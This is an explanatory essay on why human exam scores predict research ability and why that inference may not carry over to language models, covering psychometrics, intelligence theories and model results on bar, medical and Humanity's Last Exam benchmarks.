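# Why human predictors of research talent may not transfer to AI systems

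## What a test score is used to predict, in people and in language models

Universities, employers and licensing bodies use tests to predict how well people will do work that the tests do not include. Graduate schools use admissions tests and qualifying exams to help identify students likely to become capable researchers. In the past few years, developers and academics have given many of the same tests to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models now often score higher than the people who pass. Many readers interpret these scores as they would a person's. Whether they are right depends on why the tests work for people.

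### One exam and two candidates

A doctoral student in physics traditionally has to pass a qualifying exam before moving on to research. *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,034 problems from such exams, across six fields from classical mechanics to optics. In one problem, the candidate has to derive the electric fields and total capacitance of a spherical capacitor half filled with one insulating material and half with another. The pass mark for this kind of exam is usually between 40% and 70%. In the updated results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 90.4% of the 602 test problems that have no figures, where a problem counts as solved only if every answer in it is right.

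The models' scores are less comparable with students' scores than they seem, because the AI agents that verified the problems followed fixed written rules and cut 752 requests for proofs, explanations and drawings, keeping the parts that end in a checkable result. But suppose a student and a model both score 90% on the same full exam, and someone concludes that each could do research. Most physicists would think that a reasonable guess about the student.

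*Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) makes an inference close to this one. It concludes from good results on course-level problems in operations research, the mathematics of queues, inventories and similar systems, that leading models have "abilities on par with human PhD students in the field". It then tests the models more rigorously with a qualifying exam, which students in many fields must pass to become doctoral candidates.

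### Why the bet on the student is a fair one

The exam score is a predictor, meaning a measurement that someone uses to forecast something else. The thing forecast is the criterion, here performance in research, whether one judges that by publications, by supervisors' ratings or by finished projects. The usual measure of how closely the two go together is the correlation. If $x_i$ is the exam score of person $i$, $y_i$ is that person's later research performance, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over everyone in the group, then the (Pearson) correlation is

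$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \cdot \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation between the score and the criterion runs from −1 to 1. At 1, all the points lie on a rising straight line, and at 0, the score doesn't improve a straight-line prediction of the criterion.

Predictive validity is how well a predictor forecasts its criterion in a given population. *Predictive validities* (2009) uses the psychometricians Lord and Novick's standard 1968 definition, the "multiple correlation between a set of predictors and a criterion". The values for people are modest. For the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for American graduate schools, the same paper cites repeated findings of correlations in the 0.20s with first-year grades and in the 0.10s with longer-term outcomes. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation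 in the criterion that the predictor accounts for, so a score with a correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of it and one with a correlation of 0.15 for about 2%. Such a score helps a department choose among hundreds of applicants, but it is a weak guide to how any one of them will do.

Predictive validity is calculated from each person's test score and later performance, not from the content of the questions. An exam made up entirely of research-like puzzles would still have a predictive validity of zero if the people who solved them did no better in the laboratory than the people who didn't. The figure can also differ from one group of people to another.

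How well a test score predicts performance can vary even among human students who have all taken the same test. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) notes that a large meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues found that GRE scores predict performance in both master's and doctoral programmes, while some well-designed studies of a single programme have found little or no predictive power. Range restriction may explain part of the gap. A programme that admits only high scorers has a narrow range of scores, which weakens the correlation even if the test predicts well across all applicants. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading skill among primary-school children because both increase with age. Among adults the correlation mostly disappears, even though shoe size is measured the same way.

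So the prediction about the student relies on the record of earlier students from roughly the same population. The language model is outside that population, even though it takes the same exam.

### How a language model reaches the exam

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Its training begins with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly receives a passage with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word that might follow. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review (2026), gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", where "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. According to the *International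 AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, pretraining covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The training text includes web pages and books, which contain a great deal of physics.

In post-training, developers train the network further on examples of the behaviour they want and on the preferences of human workers who compare its responses. For mathematics and programming, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task whose answer a program can check, and training makes the kind of output that led to a correct answer more likely. Exam problems with one derivable result are well suited to this training. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers train them to do this well. Developers typically alternate between post-training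 and testing until the results meet their specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whereas a student sits a qualifying exam once or twice.

The finished model can answer questions directly. Developers can also turn it into an agent by adding software that lets it act repeatedly towards a goal and use tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer for running code.

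Tests of AI systems differ along the same line. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a question benchmark the tasks are short, self-contained questions with checkable answers. In an agentic task the model acts over many steps with tools, sees the results and corrects itself. Five benchmarks come up constantly in the literature:

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions at about the level of undergraduate and professional exams, in 57 subjects from chemistry to law.
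- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences at graduate level.
- GSM8K has about 8,500 word problems in grade-school arithmetic.
- HumanEval has 164 short programming exercises. The model writes a function from a description, and automatic tests check whether it works.
- SWE-bench takes real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects, and the model has to change the project's code so that its tests pass.

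The first four are question benchmarks. SWE-bench is closer to an agentic task, since a model usually has to search through a large body of code and try things out. Research is more agentic still. Leading models also score so high on the older question benchmarks that the differences between their scores have little predictive value, a problem similar to one found in studies of a single graduate programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading models above 90% on MMLU.

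### Two readings of a high score

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes that skill at one task can often predict skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. She cites work by researchers at Apple who added irrelevant details to simple word problems from a popular benchmark. In one problem a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the altered version mentions that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on such variations. Mitchell also objects that exams for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet or thousands of books. When an assumption like this is false, the exam may no longer predict success.

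Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) that a good bar exam result lets us predict that a student will make a competent lawyer, whereas an AI system's result measures only its performance on the test.

A language model's score on one benchmark measures something beyond that benchmark, because it helps predict the model's scores on others. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) used five benchmarks to predict the rest of a model's public benchmark scores, with a median error of 3.93 points. They don't claim that a few benchmarks contain most of what there is to know about a model. They predict only other benchmark scores, and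 they say that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data before.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are making different comparisons. A correlation across models means that a model that beats its rivals on one test tends to beat them on another. In the kiwi problems, a single model may solve one problem and fail on a near copy, which is compatible with such a correlation. Mitchell's sentence is wrong if it means that a model's rank on one task doesn't help predict its rank on the next. It holds up better as a warning against assuming that a model has the abilities a person with the same score would have, though the Apple tests date from 2025 and newer models may handle the kiwi problems.

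Even a high correlation between physics exam scores and research performance among models would not be enough to justify the inference from the exam. Suppose three students score 60, 75 and 90 on the exam and later complete 40, 60 and 80 of every hundred research projects they attempt. Three models get the same exam scores but complete only 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1 in both groups, and the exam ranks the models correctly. But someone who used the students' results to predict the best model's research performance would expect 80 completed projects and get 6. We can use exam scores to choose between these models, but we have to measure research performance in models to know how good they are at research.

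### The links in the inference

The step from "scored 90%" to "could do research" therefore depends on several unstated claims. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues more generally that even good evidence that a model has some capability does not establish that a benchmark result predicts performance in practice, because linking two such claims needs its own justification. The inference from exam score to research ability has four links.

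1. The abilities correlate. Models that know more physics and solve problems better must also tend to be better at research. In people these abilities do go together, for reasons that lie in how people develop and study, and a network trained on text does not automatically share those reasons.

2. The test measures the same thing. A score of 90% has to stand for the same level of the underlying ability in a model as in a person. Mitchell's point about memorised books bears on this link. A question that takes an obscure formula may separate diligent students from lazy ones, and separate nothing at all among systems that have all processed the textbook.

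3. The score did not come about by some other route. The model may have met the questions in training, or its developers may have trained it on very similar ones. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A system can also pick up an accidental cue, like the network that learned to call skin lesions malignant when there was a ruler in the photograph. The problems that Zhao and colleagues used come from major textbooks and online resources. That does not show that GPT-6 Astra had memorised the answers, but it does leave the possibility open.

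4. The untested abilities come along. The exam supplies the problem, guarantees that it has an answer and is over in hours. A researcher has to find a problem worth solving, notice when a result is wrong and keep a project on course for months. Examiners leave all this out because, in students, they can expect a fair amount of it to come with the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small failure of this kind, in which an AI agent wrote code that worked but needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

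Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about the fourth link. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on each of them to meet their customers' varied demands. Benchmark scores look much the same in either world. A high score on a physics exam would be good evidence of research ability in a deep world, but in a contingent world that ability would depend on whether the developer had also trained the model for research. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which introduces a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, does not assume a deep world. It says that high accuracy on the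 benchmark "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

If the relationship between exam scores and research ability in people did not hold for a model, its exam score would be a poor reason to think it can do research, though it might still show that ability by doing the work. Researchers can also avoid relying on human data by giving a range of models both the exam and real research tasks, then computing the correlation between exam scores and research performance across the models.

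## Why knowledge, reasoning and research skill go together in people

People who are good at arithmetic usually have larger vocabularies than average too. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this kind of pattern in scores on a variety of mental tests. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold.

The correlations are moderate, averaging about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of tests, according to earlier studies cited in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). People with better verbal skills tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster information processing. Researchers have found the same pattern in many human cultures and in several other species, including orangutans, dogs and deer.

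### One factor behind many tests

Spearman proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, lay behind the correlations. In the simplest version of his model, a person's score on test $i$ is

$$z_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $g$ is their general ability on the same scale. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $e_i$ is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the $e_i$ are independent of $g$ and of one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Ten tests with loadings of 0.67 would all correlate with one another at 0.45, and $g$ would account for 45% of the variation in each.

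Real test scores from people come close to this. The general factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation the scores share. It typically accounts for 40% to 50% of all the variation, according to Ilić and Gignac, while *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40% to 60%. Because a large part of the variation lies outside the general factor, most psychologists picture a hierarchy, with $g$ at the top, broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

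A statistical factor can summarize test scores without causing them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric *g*, a regularity in the scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the regularity. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Several mediocre thermometers agree because the temperature causes all their readings. An economic index also condenses many numbers into one, but it doesn't cause any of them. If *g* is like temperature, we can expect it to affect untested abilities, such as research, but if it is like an index, we need some other reason to think that research skill correlates with the abilities in the index.

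### Reasoning spent on knowledge

The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. A common test of it is Raven's progressive matrices, in which the candidate finds the shape that completes a pattern. Crystallised ability is the knowledge and skill people acquire from their culture and education, and vocabulary tests are a standard measure of it. A physics qualifying exam needs both, since the student has to remember how insulating materials affect an electric field and then work out what happens in a capacitor filled half with one material and half with another.

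Cattell's investment theory holds that people use fluid ability, their capacity to reason, to acquire crystallised ability, which includes their knowledge. If two pupils take the same year of chemistry, the one who reasons better works out more from each lesson and finishes the year knowing more. Interest, effort and teaching also affect how much they know, but we could still infer something about how well each pupil reasons from a test of chemical facts, even if none of the questions required reasoning.

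Knowledge also seems to help people reason. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with higher vocabulary scores made larger gains in matrix reasoning, and those with higher reasoning scores made larger gains in vocabulary. Investment theory predicts only the gains in vocabulary. The results are some evidence of influence in both directions, but the study can't rule out that something else, such as better schooling, raised both scores.

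### Four explanations for the correlations

Psychologists still disagree about why the positive manifold exists. Their explanations lead to different expectations about a learner that isn't human.

**A common cause.** Spearman thought that some property of the person improves performance on every test. Candidates include working memory, brain size and how fast the brain processes information. Krakauer cites one good piece of evidence for this view. Separately constructed sets of tests produce general factors that correlate above 0.95 with each other. The main objection is that after a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what the property is. If it turned out to be a feature of brains, such as the speed of nerve cells, a language model wouldn't have it. Something else could still make a model's abilities rise together, and Ilić and Gignac do find a general factor in language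 models' scores. But a different cause might not improve the same abilities, and in particular it might not improve research skill.

In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that test scores could correlate without a common cause, because each test samples many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them. If two tests each use 40 equally important and independent processes, and 18 of these are shared, the tests correlate at 18/40, or 0.45, without any general ability. Critics answer that some very narrow tests depend heavily on the general factor, $g$. They add that some tests with little apparent overlap correlate strongly, while two similar tasks, recalling digits forwards and recalling them backwards, often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

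On the sampling account, the correlation depends on how the test-taker solves the problems. Performance in physics exams and in the laboratory might correlate in people because both involve keeping track of units and noticing when an answer is absurd. If a model answered exam questions using processes it didn't use in the laboratory, even a very high exam score could be weak evidence about its research ability.

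The psychologists Kovacs and Conway based process overlap theory on Thomson's theory but dropped the assumption that tests sample all processes equally. In their version, as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes it, tests draw more on general executive processes, such as controlling attention, than on specialised ones. Someone with poor control of attention will therefore lose points on nearly every test. A language model may have different limits. It can process a long document in one go, so an exam that is hard for people because they have to keep many things in mind at once may not be hard for the model in the same way.

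**Mutualism.** Van der Maas and colleagues argue that abilities correlate because they help one another to grow. Language helps children to form concepts, for example, and concepts help them to learn more language. Their model borrows its mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence. If $x_i$ is the current level of ability $i$, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

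The first term is growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit, $K_i$, which depends on the person's genes and environment. The growth rate is $a_i$. The second term is the help from other abilities, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Once growth stops, each ability has settled at

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose there are only two abilities, with $M = 0.25$ in both directions. A person whose limits are 100 for reasoning and 100 for vocabulary ends up at 133 on both. A person with the same limit for reasoning but a limit of 60 for vocabulary reaches only 123 in reasoning, because the weaker vocabulary helps reasoning less. If the two limits vary equally and are uncorrelated across the population, the final abilities still correlate at $2M/(1+M^2)$, or 0.47, even though the model has no general ability in it. That correlation is within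 the range for human tests.

Gilles Gignac objects that $g$ is already stable from the age of three, whereas under mutualism the correlations should build up through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is wrong. The original model also assumes that the interactions $M$ are the same for everyone, which its proponents admit is probably false even of people. Assuming that they are also the same in a neural network, which learns chemistry, poetry and programming from the same mass of text, is a much bigger step. The network's abilities might help each other more than a child's do, or hardly at all.

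Test scores alone may not settle which explanation is right. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same pattern of correlations. They also think all the explanations might be partly true.

### Why vocabulary indicates learning ability

Teachers explain only a small share of the words an adult knows. People learn most of the rest by inferring their meanings from context. Two people who have read similar books can therefore have very different vocabularies, and the one with the larger vocabulary probably learns more from each page.

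We can put this into a simple model. Let a person's knowledge $K$ be a learning rate $L$, in facts per book, multiplied by exposure $E$, in books. (This $K$ has nothing to do with the limits in the mutualism model.) Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log K = \log L + \log E$$

If learning rate and exposure vary independently across the population, with standard deviations $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_E$ on the log scale, the correlation between log knowledge and log learning rate is

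$$r = \frac{\sigma_L}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

In a population where $\sigma_L$ is 1 and $\sigma_E$ is 0.5, about two thirds of people have had between 0.6 and 1.6 times the typical exposure, if we use natural logarithms and the logarithm of exposure is normally distributed. The correlation is 0.89, so knowledge accounts for 80% of the variation in learning rate, and a vocabulary test is a very good measure of how well people learn. If $\sigma_E is 3 instead, the range for those two thirds widens to between a twentieth and twenty times the typical exposure. The correlation falls to 0.32, and knowledge accounts for only 10% of the variation. People learn just as they did before, but most of the differences in knowledge now come from how much they have read.

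These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is probably too strict for people. Children who learn easily often enjoy reading and so read more. If log learning rate and log exposure correlate at 0.5, the correlations between vocabulary and learning rate rise from 0.89 to 0.94 and from 0.32 to 0.69. Vocabulary is therefore a better sign of learning ability when children choose how much they read. A language model's developers, by contrast, decide how much text it trains on.

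In the same model, suppose a person learns 2 facts from each book and has read 100 books, while a machine learns 0.01 facts from each book and has processed a million. The person has learned 200 facts and the machine 10,000. The machine would therefore score 50 times as high on a test of facts, even though the person learns 200 times as much from each book. Ranking them by learning ability from this test would wrongly put the machine first.

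We could correct for this by dividing knowledge by exposure. Examiners seldom need to do so with students, since those on the same course have usually read much the same things. The machine's 10,000 facts may still be useful in research, but they aren't evidence that it will quickly learn something nobody has written about.

### From test scores at thirteen to scientific work

Some of the best evidence on whether research skill also goes together with knowledge and reasoning comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which follows more than 5,000 Americans. Talent searches identified them between 1972 and 1997, mostly through high scores at about age 13 on the SAT, a college admissions test. The SAT is meant for students of 17 or 18, and by that age nearly all of the participants would have scored too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart.

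*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* reports on 1,586 participants from the top 1% of ability, more than 25 years after they took the mathematics part of the SAT at age 13. Whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, participants with higher scores were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. The score therefore contains some information about later scientific work that the degree does not. In their review *Intellectual Precocity*, the study's directors, Lubinski and Benbow (2021), also divide over 2,300 participants from the top 1% into quarters by total SAT score. The top quarter did much better than the bottom quarter on a set of rare accomplishments that included doctorates, patents and refereed publications. They conclude that there is no level beyond which more ability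 stops mattering.

Vanderbilt University's *SAT accurate predictor of future creativity and success for bright kids* (2006) describes a survey comparing 380 people who had scored high on one test in early adolescence with a group who had been graduate students in top-ranked engineering, mathematics or physical science programmes in 1992. By 2003–2004, the high scorers were just as likely as the former graduate students to hold a tenure-track position at a top research university.

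Even among the most extreme scorers, though, most people didn't become researchers. Lubinski and Benbow also report on 320 participants who were in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. About 44% of them earned doctorates, compared with under 2% of the general population, and 15% obtained a patent, compared with about 1%. But only 24% had a peer-reviewed publication, and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) found that 4.1% of a broader group of 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematics had tenure at a major research university about four decades later.

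Many of them probably didn't want to. One of the participants produced 500 musical productions, and others went into business, law or government. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) argues that interests and lifestyle preferences also affect people's choice of career, performance and persistence. The kind of ability also makes a difference. In a group of 563 participants, 160 had a patent or a refereed publication by the age of 48. SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which of four fields their work fell into, and adding a test of spatial ability, which the SAT leaves out, raised this to 18%. Those figures are about the type of work people did, not how much of it they did or how good it was.

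A study of people in the top 1% can't establish the correlation for everyone. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science, or about 4% of the variation. Most of the underlying studies used a questionnaire in which people report their own achievements, and correcting for measurement error would increase the correlation. The 0.19 figure is still similar to the correlations in the 0.10s between GRE scores and longer-term outcomes.

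Part of the correlation in people may also arise because high scorers get better opportunities. Wai and Brown suggest that ability may matter because it gets students into leading graduate programmes, where they have the chance to do creative work. A 13-year-old with an exceptional score may be offered advanced courses and later a place at a better university, and Lubinski and Benbow report that enough educational support of this kind makes an exceptional career more likely. A language model doesn't gain a supervisor or a laboratory by scoring well on an exam, so if these opportunities explain some of the correlation in people, that part has no obvious counterpart in models.

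### The conditions behind the human correlation

The inference from a test score to research ability works for people because several things are usually true of those who take the test.

Knowledge tests can indicate learning ability among people who have had similar exposure to the material. Candidates for a physics qualifying exam have mostly taken the same courses and used the same textbooks, so the differences in their scores come largely from how much each candidate learned from them. When exposure differs, the inference fails even for people. An English vocabulary test is a bad guide to the learning ability of someone who moved from Brazil last year.

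Because human memory is limited, a student can't memorise a thousand worked problems from qualifying exams and find the right one in seconds. It is easier to learn a few principles and derive the answers. An examiner who sees a correct derivation can therefore reasonably assume that the student understands the principles. This assumption is weaker for a system that can store far more text than any student.

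People's test scores reflect their wider reasoning ability partly because they haven't seen the questions before. Van der Maas and colleagues note that training can seriously bias the measurement of intelligence. Someone who has practised a particular set of matrix puzzles will score higher on them without reasoning any better about anything else. Publishers of intelligence tests therefore keep the questions confidential, and universities write new exam papers.

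People also develop in broadly the same way. By the time students sit a qualifying exam, they have spent about twenty years handling objects, arguing with other people, finishing long pieces of work and finding out that they were wrong. The exam tests almost none of this, but everyone who passes has done a good deal of it. The 13-year-olds who took the SAT could not yet do research, and their scores predicted what they would make of another ten or fifteen years of education. A language model that takes an exam after its training has no such years ahead of it, unless its developers train it further or it can learn on the job, so we would be using its score to predict what it can do now.

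## Language models on admissions, licensing and professional exams

How much an exam score shows about a candidate's current abilities depends on the exam's purpose. Admissions tests predict how applicants will do in courses they haven't started. Licensing exams, such as the bar exam for American lawyers, certify that candidates have the minimum competence to practise. Exams for professional certificates, such as those for sommeliers, sample a body of knowledge to estimate how much of it the candidate knows. Language models have taken all three kinds of exam, and each kind would have to support a different inference about them.

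### What a good score would have to mean

Admissions tests are justified by how well they predict later performance, and GRE scores correlate modestly with later grades. A language model has no later grades, and OpenAI listed among GPT-4's limitations that it did not learn from experience. To find out whether GRE scores predict learning in models, someone would have to train several models with different scores on the same new course and check whether the higher scorers learned more.

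Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that nobody would use the SAT to assess young children, because it was designed for older adolescents. Before anyone interprets a model's score as they would a person's, they want evidence that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in models as in people. Such evidence is possible in principle. The 13-year-olds in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth were also too young for the SAT, but researchers learned what their scores meant by following them for decades.

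A licensing exam is one of several checks. Most American states also require bar candidates to have a law degree, and new doctors treat patients under supervision before they work alone. The exam can leave out many abilities because candidates have to show them elsewhere. A model that passes has been through none of the other checks, so the case for its competence would have to rest on the exam alone.

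The inference from a professional certificate is the easiest to carry over. If the exam is a random sample of $n$ questions from some body of knowledge, and the candidate can answer a share $p$ of everything in it, the score will average $p$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On an exam with 120 questions, a candidate who can answer 60% of all the possible questions in a field will usually score within about nine points of 60%. This holds for any candidate, human or AI, who hasn't seen the questions before. But the score is evidence only about the kind of question on the exam. GPT-4's score of 86% on the theory questions of the Certified Sommelier exam is good evidence that it could answer a wide range of questions about wine, but no evidence that it could identify a wine by tasting it.

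### GPT-4 takes the exams

In late 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported 107 attempts by an earlier GPT model at the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, with different prompts and settings. The model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, but below the 58% to 62% that candidates need to pass in many states.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on more than thirty exams and contests. Some of the results, with OpenAI's estimates of the percentile among human candidates, were:

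| Purpose in people | Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast later grades | LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| Forecast later grades | GRE Verbal | 154 of 170 (63rd) | 169 of 170 (99th) |
| Forecast later grades | GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| Certify competence | Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| Sample knowledge | Certified Sommelier, theory | 58% | 86% |
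| Sample knowledge | Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% |

OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. A minority of the problems had appeared in the training data, so the company also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. The later training on human feedback, which made GPT-4 a helpful assistant, did not change its multiple-choice results on average. This suggests that the model got most of its exam ability from learning to predict text.

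GPT-4's bar exam result stood out even at the time. It scored 80 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5, compared with a gain of 48 on the LSAT, although half the marks on the bar exam are for written answers. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 at GRE writing, and both models got only 2 out of 5 on each of the two Advanced Placement English exams.

### The 90th percentile of whom?

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4. OpenAI cited none, and the organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't publish percentiles, but the figure matches an unofficial conversion chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. The median score on the February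 chart is about 264, compared with about 282 in July.

Martínez placed the same GPT-4 score in several groups of candidates:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

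The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. For the other two, Martínez had to estimate how first-timers' scores are distributed. He assumed a normal curve, took a mean of 287.6 from official figures and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. If $F(x)$ is the share of first-timers who score below $x$, and the pass mark is 270, then the share of successful candidates who score below $x$ is

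$$\frac{F(x)-F(270)}{1-F(270)}$$

He estimates that 62% of test-takers scored below GPT-4's 298 and 31% scored below the pass mark, so GPT-4 outscored about 45% of those who passed (0.31/0.69). Its score is the same, but its percentile falls from the 90th to the 45th because it is compared with a stronger group.

The bottom row is the appropriate one for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers. It shows that about 85% of the successful candidates did better than GPT-4 in the written part. This figure is rough because it is based on the assumption, which Martínez admits is implausible, that everyone who scored below 135 in the written part failed the whole exam.

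The written marks are also uncertain. Official graders follow a detailed rubric and first mark 30 practice essays to make sure they agree. The researchers who marked GPT-4's answers compared them with published good answers from Maryland, whose marks are unknown, and they didn't mark blind at first. The multiple-choice result is more reliable, because when Martínez repeated that part, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% originally.

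GPT-4's score depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question, and 79.5% with detailed instructions and worked examples. Among successful candidates, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Students' results don't usually depend this much on the wording of the instructions.

The original researchers reject Martínez's lower estimate of GPT-4's percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Both sides can still accept that GPT-4 passed. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, who helped run the test, put its total at 297. Even Arizona's high pass mark is only 273. GPT-4 had 158 points from multiple choice, so it needed just 112 from the written part to reach 270, the most common pass mark. By Martínez's estimates, fewer than one in twenty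 first-time candidates score that low on the written part. A licence depends on the pass mark and not on rank, so the percentile dispute hardly matters for licensing, though it matters a good deal for the claim that GPT-4 was better than most lawyers.

### Scores since GPT-4

In medicine, scores rose quickly from one model to the next. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) tested three models on exams for medical specialists, each with 120 questions and a pass mark of 60%. GPT-3.5 passed none of them. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 62% of the exams, and a version from January 2024 passed 75%. But the June version failed every exam in eight specialties, most of them branches of dentistry. A high average across medicine would have been a poor guide to its knowledge of dentistry, because the sampling argument holds only for the field the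 questions are drawn from.

As models approached full marks on older tests, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam to be harder. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions in over a hundred subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. About 13,000 questions passed, and human experts then reviewed them and selected the final 2,500.

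The first scores were therefore low partly by design. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, and its o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. In January 2026, Riemer and Peter of the University of Sydney reported a top score of 38.3%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. By 12 February, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. These figures come from different testers and settings, so small gaps between them mean little, but differences in testing can't explain a rise from 8% to over 50% in about a year and a half.

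The filter also keeps questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. An error rate that high is hard to reconcile with the score of around 90% that Live Science gives for human experts in their own fields. Either way, nobody knows exactly what score a perfect candidate would get.

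Of the three kinds of exam, Humanity's Last Exam is closest to a professional certificate, but no profession covers all its subjects. Hardly anyone knows hummingbird anatomy, the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew and advanced category theory. So there is no group of people who scored 50% on the whole exam and whose later careers we could study to learn what such a score predicts. We therefore can't use human outcomes to interpret a model's score, as we might with the GRE. A high score is still evidence that the model knows a lot of specialised material and can reason with it.

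### Exam results beside the work itself

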